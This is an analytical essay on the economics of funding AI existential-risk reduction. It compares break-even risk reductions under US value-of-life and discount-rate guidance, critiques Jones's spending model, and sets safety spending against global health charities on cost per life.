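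The $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1.5 in 100,000 ($10 billion divided by $646 trillion), or by about 1.9 in 100,000 if only living Americans count. Ord's 10% risk for the century is about 1% per decade when spread evenly, so the work must remove roughly 0.15% of the decade's AI risk to break even. If its share of the 0.1-point reduction were proportional to its cost, it would lower the risk by about 3 in 100,000, twice the break-even amount. But the actual effect could be far larger or close to zero.

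The simpler example at the start, with the same $10 billion, gave a threshold of 3 in a million, about a fifth of this one. The difference comes from changing one assumption after another:

| Assumption | Break-even reduction for $10 billion |
|---|---|
| All 340 million Americans die, $10 million per life, no discounting | 2.9 in a million |
| Population of 330 million | 3.0 in a million |
| $7 million per life | 4.3 in a million |
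| Five ninths of Americans die | 7.8 in a million |
| Benefit arrives after ten years, discounted at 7% | 15 in a million |
| Only Americans already alive count | 19 in a million |

The low value of life and the high discount rate are deliberately cautious, but the factor of five ninths comes from defining a global catastrophe by its minimum death toll. For an analyst who expects an AI catastrophe to kill everyone, that factor doesn't apply, and the threshold for all Americans falls to about 9 in a million. The two figures don't conflict, because one is the reduction required in the chance of extinction on plain assumptions and the other is the reduction required in the chance of a less deadly event on cautious assumptions.

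Shulman and Thornley cite the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) as a precedent for applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. They also credit Posner with an objection similar to their own, that counting every future generation goes too far.

They are more critical of Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which they give as an example of mixing two standards. They think it is a mistake to count future generations when calculating a measure's cost per life saved, and then compare that cost with what governments normally pay to save a life. The threshold of 1 in 10 trillion comes from the same mixture, and a government that funded everything above it would soon lose its voters' support.

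### What current US guidance does to the result

The DOT now values a life at $14.2 million, under guidance that took effect in March 2026. That is 20% above the 2021 value that Shulman and Thornley used in the preferred case and about double the $7 million they used in the cautious one. Part of the increase is inflation, which also raises the cost of the measures, so the real increase is smaller.

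The official discount rates, by contrast, are back at 3% and 7%. An executive order from the White House (2025) instructed OMB to reinstate the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, in place of the 2023 version. As American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains, the 3% rate represents society's preference for having benefits sooner, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital.

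In March, OMB (2026) published different discount rates for a companion document, Circular A-94, but these are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy. OMB states that they don't apply to regulatory analysis or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. Circular A-4 doesn't fit perfectly either, because it is written for regulations, and a research programme is public spending. Shulman and Thornley use its rates as the standard way for a government to value safety.

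The economist Joseph Cordes was one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, which had proposed a discount rate of 1.7%. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a single figure of 1.7% suggests false precision and reflects years when monetary policy deliberately held interest rates down. He suggests a default of about 3%, with 2% as the lower value and 4% or 5% as the upper, and notes that the British government uses 3.5%. On this view, the 7% rate is too high and the 3% rows below are more reasonable.

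| Value per life and discount rate | $400 billion set, all Americans | $10 billion for AI, all Americans | $10 billion for AI, living Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million, 7% (cautious case) | 0.062 points | 15 in a million | 19 in a million |
| $11.8 million, 3% (preferred case) | 0.025 points | 6 in a million | 8 in a million |
| $14.2 million, 7% (current guidance) | 0.030 points | 8 in a million | 9 in a million |
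| $14.2 million, 3% (current guidance) | 0.021 points | 5 in a million | 6 in a million |

These rows keep the population of 330 million and the five-ninths death share. Using current guidance roughly halves the cautious thresholds at a 7% rate and cuts them to a third at 3%. The choice of official values therefore matters less than the size of the risk reduction, which informed people could easily disagree about by a factor of a hundred.

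A change at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could matter more. In January 2026, EPA issued an air-pollution rule for gas turbines and announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on avoided harm to health while it looked for better techniques. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), EPA reasoned that comparing costs with monetised health benefits conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. EPA would still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent, but an agency can't calculate a break-even probability without a dollar value for the loss.

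EPA's reason also applies more strongly to AI than to turbines, because nobody has observed the harm in question. Break-even analysis leaves the risk reduction unspecified, but it still requires a value for the loss. Shulman and Thornley's claim that cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool of American government also depends on agencies continuing to use it.

### Does a price for small risks apply when everyone may die?

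Economists estimate the VSL from people's choices to accept or avoid small risks to their own lives. If one of these people dies, their family, savings and society remain, but an AI catastrophe could destroy all of these together.

For people who care only about their own survival, this makes no difference, because a cut of 0.055 points in their risk of death is worth the same to them whatever happens to everyone else. Most people care about others' survival too, and parents would presumably pay more for a measure that also protects their children. Analysts can't simply add that extra amount, because the children's lives are already counted in the total. Shulman and Thornley accept the usual reason for leaving out what people would pay for each other's safety, which is that people also care about the costs others bear, and the two concerns roughly cancel out.

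The calculation still omits some losses, so the true break-even reduction is lower than the calculated one. A person might value the survival of a language, a religion or a scientific project beyond the survival of the people involved in it, and no study of wages in dangerous jobs could detect this. The calculation also excludes the harm to survivors of a catastrophe that killed five people in nine, who would lose most of their relatives and much of their livelihood.

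Shulman and Thornley also suggest adjusting for how people would die. EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher value for avoiding cancer deaths than for avoiding accidental deaths, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same holds for nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They don't extend the point to AI, where we don't know how people would die.

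The benefits of reducing catastrophic risk are also less certain than those of ordinary safety spending. A road-safety programme that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation will prevent roughly that number. Measures that cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one, in which case they save at least 183 million Americans. An expected-value calculation treats the two programmes as equal. A government that especially fears disasters from which the country couldn't recover would pay more for the second, while one that wants to be reasonably sure of saving somebody would prefer the road-safety programme. The VSL can't be used to decide between these preferences.

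The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, call the VSL a local measure, meaning it is accurate only for small changes in risk. They expect that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death or a high probability of it, but they use it anyway because governments do. On its own, this suggests that a VSL calculation undervalues protection against catastrophe, but the paper also reports that VSL estimates usually fall between 3 and 10 times average lifetime income or consumption, and nobody can pay several times what they will ever earn.

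The two points are compatible only if they concern different sums. There may be no limit to the compensation a person would demand for accepting certain death, but a person can pay only a limited amount to escape it.

### Where income sets a limit

Whether that limit matters depends on how much risk the government is paying to reduce. Even on the cautious assumptions, the AI programme breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by a little under 1 in 100,000, at a cost of about $30 per person. This trade of money for safety is smaller than the ones economists use to measure the VSL.

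The method works somewhat less well for the $400 billion set of measures, which costs about $1,200 per person and lowers the risk of death by about 5 in 10,000, or about 28 in 10,000 in the preferred case. Using Shulman and Thornley's values, the larger reduction is worth roughly $24,000 per person, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four. Many families couldn't pay that without selling their home, so a benefit of 20 times the cost probably overstates what people would pay. But the family's share of the cost is only about $4,800, so the benefit could still comfortably exceed the cost even if the ratio were much lower.

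A stricter test caps the value of a life at one lifetime's income. With the VSL at 3 to 10 times that amount, the cap multiplies every threshold by 3 to 10. The whole set would then need a reduction of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, so the assumed 0.1 would no longer be enough. The AI work would need a reduction of 5 to 15 in 100,000, which is at most about 1.5% of the decade's AI risk on Ord's estimate. The cap is too strict for small risks, since people are known to pay more than this for safety, but it shows that the argument for the AI work has more room for error than the argument for the whole set.

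Medical spending thresholds give a similar result. At $100,000 per life-year, Shulman and Thornley calculate that a 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the set costs. Applying the 80% share, which they don't do here, leaves about $330 billion for living Americans, which is less than the cost. The $412 billion is also slightly high because they value plain life-years at a rate meant for quality-adjusted ones. The set's benefits to living people therefore exceed its cost only if we use the VSL or expect a reduction larger than 0.1 points. At $100,000 per life-year, the AI work needs a reduction of about 3 in 100,000 to break even, still a small fraction of the estimated risk.

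Income also matters when a government faces several large dangers at once. In their slides for *Death and Destruction*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) treat the cost of averting each catastrophe as a permanent tax on consumption. They imagine a society facing five potential catastrophes, each worth averting if it were the only one, and show that the best policy may be to avert only three. Each tax leaves people with less to spend on the next danger, so averting each one can pass its own cost-benefit test even when people would not want to pay to avert them all. In a later paper, Martin and Pindyck add an opposing effect, in which general economic uncertainty raises the amount people will pay to avert a pandemic.

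The warning matters little for a programme of this size. Spread over ten years, $400 billion is about 0.1% of what the United States produces annually, and the AI work is about a fortieth of that. Nobody would have to give up protection against one danger to afford protection against another. The warning would matter much more for a government deciding how much to spend in total, or considering measures that cost several per cent of national income.

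### Poorer countries and benefits abroad

The calculation so far applies to a large, rich country. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, a country of 50 million people with a tenth of American income per head would have a VSL of about $700,000 on the cautious assumptions. With the same death share and discount rate, a $10 billion programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to break even there. That is about 65 times the American threshold and nearly a tenth of the decade's AI risk on Ord's figures. The country's people have as much to lose as anyone, but it has no reason to fund the programme alone.

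Assuming that VSLs are proportional to income also changes the figure for the whole world. Valuing all 8 billion people at $10 million each gave a threshold of about 1 in 8 million for spending $10 billion. Under the income assumption, each country's share of the loss equals its share of world output. The American share is about a quarter, so the worldwide loss is only about four times the American loss, and the threshold is closer to 1 in 1.4 million. Many people will object that this counts a Kenyan's death as a small fraction of an American's. A VSL describes what people can and will pay, which is a sensible basis for spending their own taxes but a poor measure of how much their lives matter.

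The reinstated 2003 circular, as Cordes quotes it, directs American agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects beyond its borders separately. The 2023 version described situations in which agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including benefits to foreigners, partly because saving their lives is morally important and partly because the Biden administration already counted harm abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

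For environmental benefits, Cordes suggests a compromise that would also work here: report the domestic result, treat the full global benefit as an upper bound, and show a range in between. The reason is that research indicates Americans will pay something for benefits to people in other countries, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit. On the cautious assumptions, the AI work breaks even at a risk reduction of 15 in a million if only Americans count, and about 0.6 in a million if every life on Earth is valued at the same $7 million. If Americans value each dollar of benefit to foreigners at ten cents, the figure is about 4 in a million.

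Foreign governments could also share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States shouldn't fund it alone, but a group of countries could fund it together and each gain more than it paid. If other countries paid half of the $10 billion for AI work, the American break-even reduction would fall from 15 to about 8 in a million. Each country would still prefer that the others pay, because a safer AI system protects it equally no matter who funded the research.

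## What share of national income would present lives alone justify?

Jones concludes that, in most of the cases he examines, the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety, even if it gives no weight to future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), or about 300 times the yearly AI spending in Shulman and Thornley's package.

However, the calculation appears to contain a mistake. It counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If it included the cost of all ten years and kept its other assumptions, a 1% risk would justify no spending on behalf of people alive now, while a 10% risk would justify about 16% of GDP a year.

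### The Covid comparison

The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic as people cut back their economic activity. Jones treats this loss as what Americans spent to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade, so a comparable sum might be worth spending to reduce that risk.

He puts little weight on the analogy, partly because nobody chose 4% as the right amount. In 2020, he and two co-authors estimated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. The pandemic was also short. If 4% of one year's GDP were spread over a decade of safety work, it would come to 0.4% a year, or roughly $115 billion. Spending 4% every year for ten years would cost ten times the Covid loss.

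Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is a firmer basis for an estimate. If the catastrophe would come in 10 to 20 years, that sum spread over that time is 5% to 10% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending might remove only a little of it.

### Consumption now or survival later

Jones's model takes this into account. A representative American divides income between consumption and mitigation for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Mitigation leaves less to consume during the period but improves the chance of living beyond it. The best amount is the point at which one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival that the dollar could buy. The rule can be written as a product of three terms:

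s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on mitigation. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones considers low, the product of the three terms is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

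The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The baseline risk is δ₀, the share of it that money can remove is φ, and α determines how quickly spending x removes that share. In the main case, the baseline risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP (about $29 trillion) would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much risk safety spending removes, and the draft varies them widely.

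### Results from 15.8% of GDP to zero

In the March 2025 draft, the best share in the main case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
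| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe would come after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

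The best share falls when mitigation is either much less or much more effective than in the main case. When it is much more effective, a smaller budget is enough to remove most of the risk that mitigation can remove. The last row adds as many future people as are alive now. Each of their lives counts twice as much as a present one, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average 40-year-old American.

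Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a baseline risk from 0% to 2%. With no weight on future people, the best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. Including one future generation raised the average to 18.4% and reduced the proportion of simulations with a best share of zero to 15%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average was 20.7%, still with no weight on future people.

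The later versions have the same results. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the equations, parameter values and simulation results, and the abstract of the published chapter repeats the conclusion about 1% of GDP. In January 2026, Gilson still reported an average slightly above 8% and zero spending in about a third of the simulations.

### The lowest risk that justifies any spending

In the model, spending is zero when even the first dollar costs more than the benefit it brings. Jones gives this condition but doesn't calculate the baseline risk at which it holds, although that risk follows from his main assumptions.

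The value of life starts at 180 years of consumption. After ten years, a 40-year-old has 30 years left to live instead of 40, so three quarters of that value remains. Discounting at about 1% a year reduces it further, to about 122. Money can remove half the risk. Spending all of GDP for ten years would have an effectiveness of about 10 × 0.5 = 5 on the draft's approximation, or 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 on its exact formula. The first dollar is then worth spending only if:

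baseline risk > 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) = 0.24%

The approximation gives 0.33%. Below that range, the best budget for protecting present lives is zero because, on this curve, the first dollar has only a modest effect.

Including one future generation triples the value at stake, according to the draft, so the threshold falls to a third, or 0.08% to 0.11%. But the 29.5% result fits a value about 3.67 times as large. The draft seems to discount present lives for the ten years before the catastrophe, but not future lives. If so, the exact threshold is 0.06%.

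### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

All these thresholds depend on how the model measures time. The draft treats ten years as one unit, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit of spending. A programme that takes 15.8% of GDP each year therefore reduces the risk by as much as spending 1.58 years of GDP would. But the draft sets the value of life at 180, which is measured in years of consumption. In ten-year units, it should be 18. This mismatch makes survival look ten times more valuable relative to the consumption people give up, which has the same effect as counting only one year of the programme's cost.

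In the main case, the programme costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If each life is valued at 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP (the model treats GDP and consumption as equal when there is no mitigation), so the cost is about four times the benefit. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 12% of GDP a year for ten years, which is less than the 15.8% a year spent under the supposed best policy to remove a third of it.

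Jones's introduction doesn't have this problem because it spreads the $100,000 over 10 to 20 years. The August 2025 slides have the same mismatch as the draft.

Correcting this means charging for all ten years, which multiplies the cost of each dollar of yearly spending by ten. The baseline risk must then also be ten times higher to justify the same budget. (Discounting the later payments at 1% a year would make the factor about 9.6.) The table uses the exact formula and keeps every other assumption in the main case. Only the 15.8% and 29.5% in the middle column come from the draft.

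| | One year charged, as in the draft | All ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk that justifies spending, present lives only | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Lowest risk that justifies spending, one future generation | 0.06% to 0.08% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Best share of GDP at 1% risk, present lives only | 15.8% | 0 |
| Best share of GDP at 1% risk, one future generation | 29.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Best share of GDP at 5% risk, present lives only | 33% | 8.3% |
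| Best share of GDP at 10% risk, present lives only | 40% | 15.8% |

With the approximate formula, the threshold for present lives rises from 0.33% to 3.3%. A rough calculation over the same ranges suggests that the best budget would be zero in about five in six of the random simulations, instead of one in three.

A smaller problem is that the model measures spending as a share of GDP but the value of life in years of consumption. American GDP per person is about 50% higher than consumption per person, so measuring both in dollars raises the threshold further, from 2.4% to about 3.6%.

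So the model's own assumptions don't support the claim that a 1% risk justifies large spending for present lives alone. But at 5% and 10%, the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers, the corrected model still supports spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP a year. As Jones describes them, those answers aren't limited to ten years, so the risk for this decade could be well below them. The result now depends largely on the size of the baseline risk, whereas in the draft almost any risk above a quarter of a percent was enough.

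### What the first dollars achieve

The result also depends on how much the first dollars of safety spending reduce the risk. Under the main assumptions, a $10 billion programme lowers it by only about 1 in a million, but would need to lower it by 3 in a million to break even for living Americans. Optimal spending is zero in the corrected model for the same reason, because the first dollars reduce the risk too little to justify their cost.

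Greaves and MacAskill are much more optimistic. Their estimate for AI work, 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, makes each dollar roughly 80 times as effective as in Jones's main case. If they are right, the programme easily passes. Their estimate is no better documented than his, but it is for a small, well-chosen programme, while his starts from what an entire year's GDP could do. Spending that much would mean funding a lot of work beyond the best research projects, so its average effect is a poor guide to what the first $10 billion would do.

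Corrected for the ten years, the simpler rule with the fixed elasticity gives 0.01 × 1% × 18, or about 0.18% of GDP, roughly $50 billion a year. Some spending is therefore justified at a 1% risk under this rule, while none is under the full model, because a fixed elasticity makes the first dollars extremely effective. Each 1% increase in the budget removes the same proportion of the risk, even when 1% of the budget is almost nothing.

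Jones's slides end with a much smaller figure than the draft's. He calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year. Over ten years, that comes to $1 trillion. If the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, as in the simple example with 340 million American lives, the spending breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is 3% of a 1% risk. In the main case it would reduce the risk by only about 0.01 points, so it would not break even, but a programme three times as effective would. The case for $100 billion a year is therefore plausible, but not straightforward.

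### Lashkari's objections

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper admirably bold in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, but questions most of its inputs. He sees the danger from AI as more speculative than Covid, which clearly killed people and had well-defined economic costs, and finds it less clear what the money would buy. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI. Yet he estimates that only about 0.6% to 1.2% of US spending goes to climate mitigation and prevention. Spending 8% on AI risk would be unusual by comparison, but the figures don't show that 1% is too much, because the country may underspend on climate too.

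Lashkari also doubts the survey evidence. People tend to compress probabilities, give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and answer differently when the wording changes. He quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who complains that people already worried about existential risk funded, phrased and analysed the survey, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who thinks many of its questions take a doomer's perspective. The respondents were researchers with papers at leading venues, so the funding doesn't make their answers wrong. The wording is a bigger worry, because changing it moved the median from 5% to 10%. Once the cost of all ten years is included, reporting a true probability of 2% as 5% would change whether any spending is worthwhile.

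His objection about the choice itself is harder to answer. The model separates investment in safety from the development of AI, but Lashkari notes that most of the proposals in a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect how AI develops. A licensing rule may cost the government little and still delay a useful drug. A budget that counts only spending would leave out the harm from that delay, though it would also miss some of the cheapest ways to improve safety. He adds that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP, so even the smallest budget in Jones's headline claim would match the country's entire investment in AI.

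The model also makes a single decision for the whole period, but governments will learn more about the danger as AI develops. A government could fund research for two years and then reconsider, which makes a modest early budget easier to defend than a ten-year commitment. Lashkari also suggests allowing for ambiguity aversion, a preference for actions that do well under the worst plausible probabilities. Its effect depends on which quantities are uncertain. If only the baseline risk is uncertain, the cautious choice is to assume it is high and spend more. If the effectiveness of spending is uncertain too, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, which makes spending pointless.

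He also asks about catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as an extreme concentration of power. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price those.

### What people would pay for complete safety

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates the most that society would pay for a guarantee of safety, leaving effectiveness out. It compares two futures in which AI takes over the economy and makes it grow very fast. In one, AI may cause human extinction. In the other, it certainly won't, but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year, forever. The willingness to pay is the share that makes the two futures equally good.

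Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth about 70% or more of yearly consumption across the main set of assumptions. With consumption growing at 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the figure is 87.5%. If there is also a 10% chance that an AI system which starts out safe goes wrong after 50 years and kills everyone, the figure rises to 93.9%. Even with both chances at 1%, people would pay at least 10% of yearly consumption in every case.

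These sums are less strange than they look because consumption is growing so quickly. With 30% annual growth, giving up 87.5% of consumption delays any given standard of living by about seven years. The first years would still be hard, since people would live on an eighth of what they consume today.

Growiec and Prettner count an endless, discounted future, so their 87.5% isn't based on present lives alone. But limiting the horizon to the 40 years that an average American has left lowers it only to about 79%, because a shorter future reduces both what people stand to lose and the number of years they have to pay.

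The shape of the utility function matters far more. Economists describe it with a number, θ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people are. When θ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. People near the ceiling would lose little wellbeing by becoming poorer and all of it by dying, so they would spend almost anything to survive. The figures above all use θ = 1. Growiec and Prettner prefer a higher value, which most of the studies they cite support, and say that people would then give up almost all their consumption.

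Lashkari's slides point in the other direction. He infers a θ of about 0.3 to 0.8 from how the value of a statistical life rises with income. To show how much this matters, the next table applies their utility function to someone with 40 years left, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The first three rows keep the starting consumption implied by their published results, which is about 47,000 times the level at which people die.

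| θ | One year of life is worth | Share paid to remove a 1% risk | Share paid to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 years of consumption | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 10.8 years | 14% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 430 years | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1, with life valued at $10 million | 4.5 years | 9% | 61% |
| 1.5, with life valued at $10 million | 4.5 years | 21% | 80% |

The third row is hard to believe. If $10 million per life makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption, a figure of 430 implies a value of nearly $1 billion per life, about a hundred times the value implied by people's choices. The result comes mostly from the starting point. If the 47,000 refers to American consumption, this implies that people die only when they have little more than a dollar a year, so someone can become extremely poor while losing almost no wellbeing. When the value of life matches observed choices,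 as in the last two rows, θ matters much less. People would still pay most of their consumption to remove a 10% risk, but only 9% to 21% to remove a 1% risk.

This also explains why θ has little effect on Jones's result. He sets θ at 2 but fixes the value of life separately at $10 million, so the lowest risk that justifies any spending is the same for every θ.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2020. That is so far below any of their figures that some increase was very probably worthwhile. But a government can't work out how much to spend from willingness to pay for a guarantee of safety, because no such guarantee is available. In Jones's main case, no budget removes more than half of the risk.

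## Does AI safety save present lives more cheaply than the alternatives?

A safety programme can be worth funding for a government but not for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. The government needs the programme to cost less than its citizens would pay for the protection, while the donor needs it to save more lives than the same money would elsewhere, which is a much harder test. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 across four programmes it funded between 2022 and 2024, which provide vitamin A supplements, malaria medicine, vaccination incentives and bed nets. The American government values a life at $10 million, about 2,000 to 3,000 times as much.

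The $10 million that protection is worth to the people who get it is easy to confuse with the $5,000 or so that it costs a charity to save a life. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post summarising Jones's paper, concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024. (An OOM is an order of magnitude.) A reader objected that the money would save far more people if it went to those charities. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, and replied that Jones was addressing policymakers in terms they already use.

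In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) uses headphones to make the same distinction. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in better mental health and productivity. He wouldn't pay that, because excellent headphones cost less than $500.

The two tests give different break-even prices for reducing AI risk. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. Saving that many people through GiveWell's programmes would cost $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion, if the programmes could absorb the money at the same cost per life, so a donor should pay no more than that for a basis point. The US government can pay up to $340 billion, because a basis point saves 34,000 Americans in expectation, valued at $10 million each. At prices in between, the reduction is worth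 buying for the government, but a donor would save more lives through GiveWell's programmes.

### Lewis's $9,200 per life-year

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, by Gregory Lewis, estimates what reducing the risk of extinction is worth if only actual people count, not possible ones. Lewis estimates that everyone alive in 2018 had 247 billion life-years left between them. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of the risk. Each year of the project then lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million and saves an expected 247,000 life-years. Lewis uses ranges of values instead of single numbers, and his averages are somewhat higher, at 1.3 in a million and 330,000 life-years.

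Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reports a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The figures differ because the first divides the cost by the average number of life-years saved, while the second averages the cost per life-year across possible outcomes. Suppose the project is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 560,000. It saves 330,000 on average, at about $3,000 each. But the cost per life-year is $10,000 in the bad case and about $1,800 in the good one, which average to $5,900. The bad cases raise the mean even though they account for few of the life-years saved. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible should use the $3,000, because that is the cost per expected life-year, which the $9,200 overstates by a factor of three.

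Even at $3,000 per life-year, the project is much less cost-effective than the best global health charities. If a child saved by GiveWell's programmes lives another 60 years, each life-year costs about $60 to $90, so Lewis's project is at least 30 times as expensive. Counting lives instead of life-years narrows the gap, because these charities mostly save young children while extinction would kill people of every age. Lewis's project saves a life for about $100,000, roughly 20 to 30 times GiveWell's figure.

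Lewis makes a more modest claim, that the project compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. This is true even at the top of his range, given the American threshold of about $100,000 per QALY that Shulman and Thornley mention. Adjusting for health wouldn't change that. Lewis points out that the adjustment would double the cost per year of life only if every survivor were treated as living with something as bad as major depression or blindness.

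But the comparison only works for someone who values a year of life equally in every country, and health ministries don't. If the United States paid for the project and counted only the 14.6 billion life-years its own people have left, the cost would be about $53,000 per life-year by simple division, or $156,000 using Lewis's mean. The first figure is well below the American threshold, and the second is well above it.

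Lewis also notes that changing the shape of the assumed distributions can change the result by a factor of two, and that the estimate counts only years of life as a benefit. A commenter adds that work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which are far more likely, and wouldn't be surprised if that raised the value tenfold. The commenter's example was an engineered pandemic, where it is easy to see how the same precautions help against both. For AI, the overlap depends on the work, since research on keeping control of very capable systems may do little to prevent ordinary accidents.

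Another commenter doubts that the average human life-year is good. Lewis cites surveys in which most people in almost every country call themselves happy, and the commenter replies that people may tend to overrate their own lives. The dispute matters less to this comparison than it seems to, because malaria charities also add years of life.

### The same billion at $125 per life

In the discussion under Lewis's post, a commenter quotes their own estimate, which is about 800 times cheaper. It assumes a 1 in 10 risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research removes 1% of that risk. The research would then lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, saving an expected 8 million of 8 billion people at $125 each. The commenter says they are probably less optimistic than this, but still prefer AI safety to poverty reduction for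 the sake of people alive now or born during the commenter's lifetime.

Both estimates assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a risk, yet they differ almost a thousandfold. A factor of ten comes from the size of the risk, which is 10% in the comment and 1% in Lewis's model. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from how long the spending reduces the risk. Lewis's model requires $1 billion every year to remove 1% of that year's risk, while the comment assumes that a single $1 billion removes 1% of the risk for the full 50 years.

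Which treatment is right depends on what the money funds. Lewis took his figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who were writing about biological threats. Much of biosecurity is a service, such as disease surveillance, that stops protecting people when the funding stops. By contrast, if someone finds a reliable way to detect deception in an AI system, developers can keep using it for free, although it may fail on the next generation of systems. The commenter's assumption suits AI research better than Lewis's, but 50 years of undiminished effect is the most favourable version of that assumption.

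The $125 figure also counts people who would have died of other causes before the catastrophe. If the danger is spread evenly over 50 years, that includes many people alive today, and the rest would be older by then. If remaining lifespans are spread evenly between zero and 70 years, the average person now alive would lose roughly 16 years instead of 35. That makes about $8 per life-year, still less than a seventh of GiveWell's cost.

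Another commenter describes the model in which 10,000 researchers lower the risk from 7% to 6% over ten years. At £50,000 per researcher per year, that costs £5 billion, or about £2 per QALY. The commenter, who helped build the model, now thinks the cost should be 10 to 100 times higher. They call the £50,000 figure unreasonable and say the size of the effect was "pulled from the air".

### Dollars per basis point

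Dividing each programme's cost by the absolute risk reduction that its authors assume puts the estimates on one scale.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on Lewis's post | $1 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $0.1 billion | $125 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk | $10 billion | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 points | $40 billion | $50,000 to $90,000 |
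| Lewis | $1 billion a year for a century lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% | roughly $100 billion | $100,000 to $125,000 |
| Jones, first dollars in the main case | a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% | $840 billion | $1 million |

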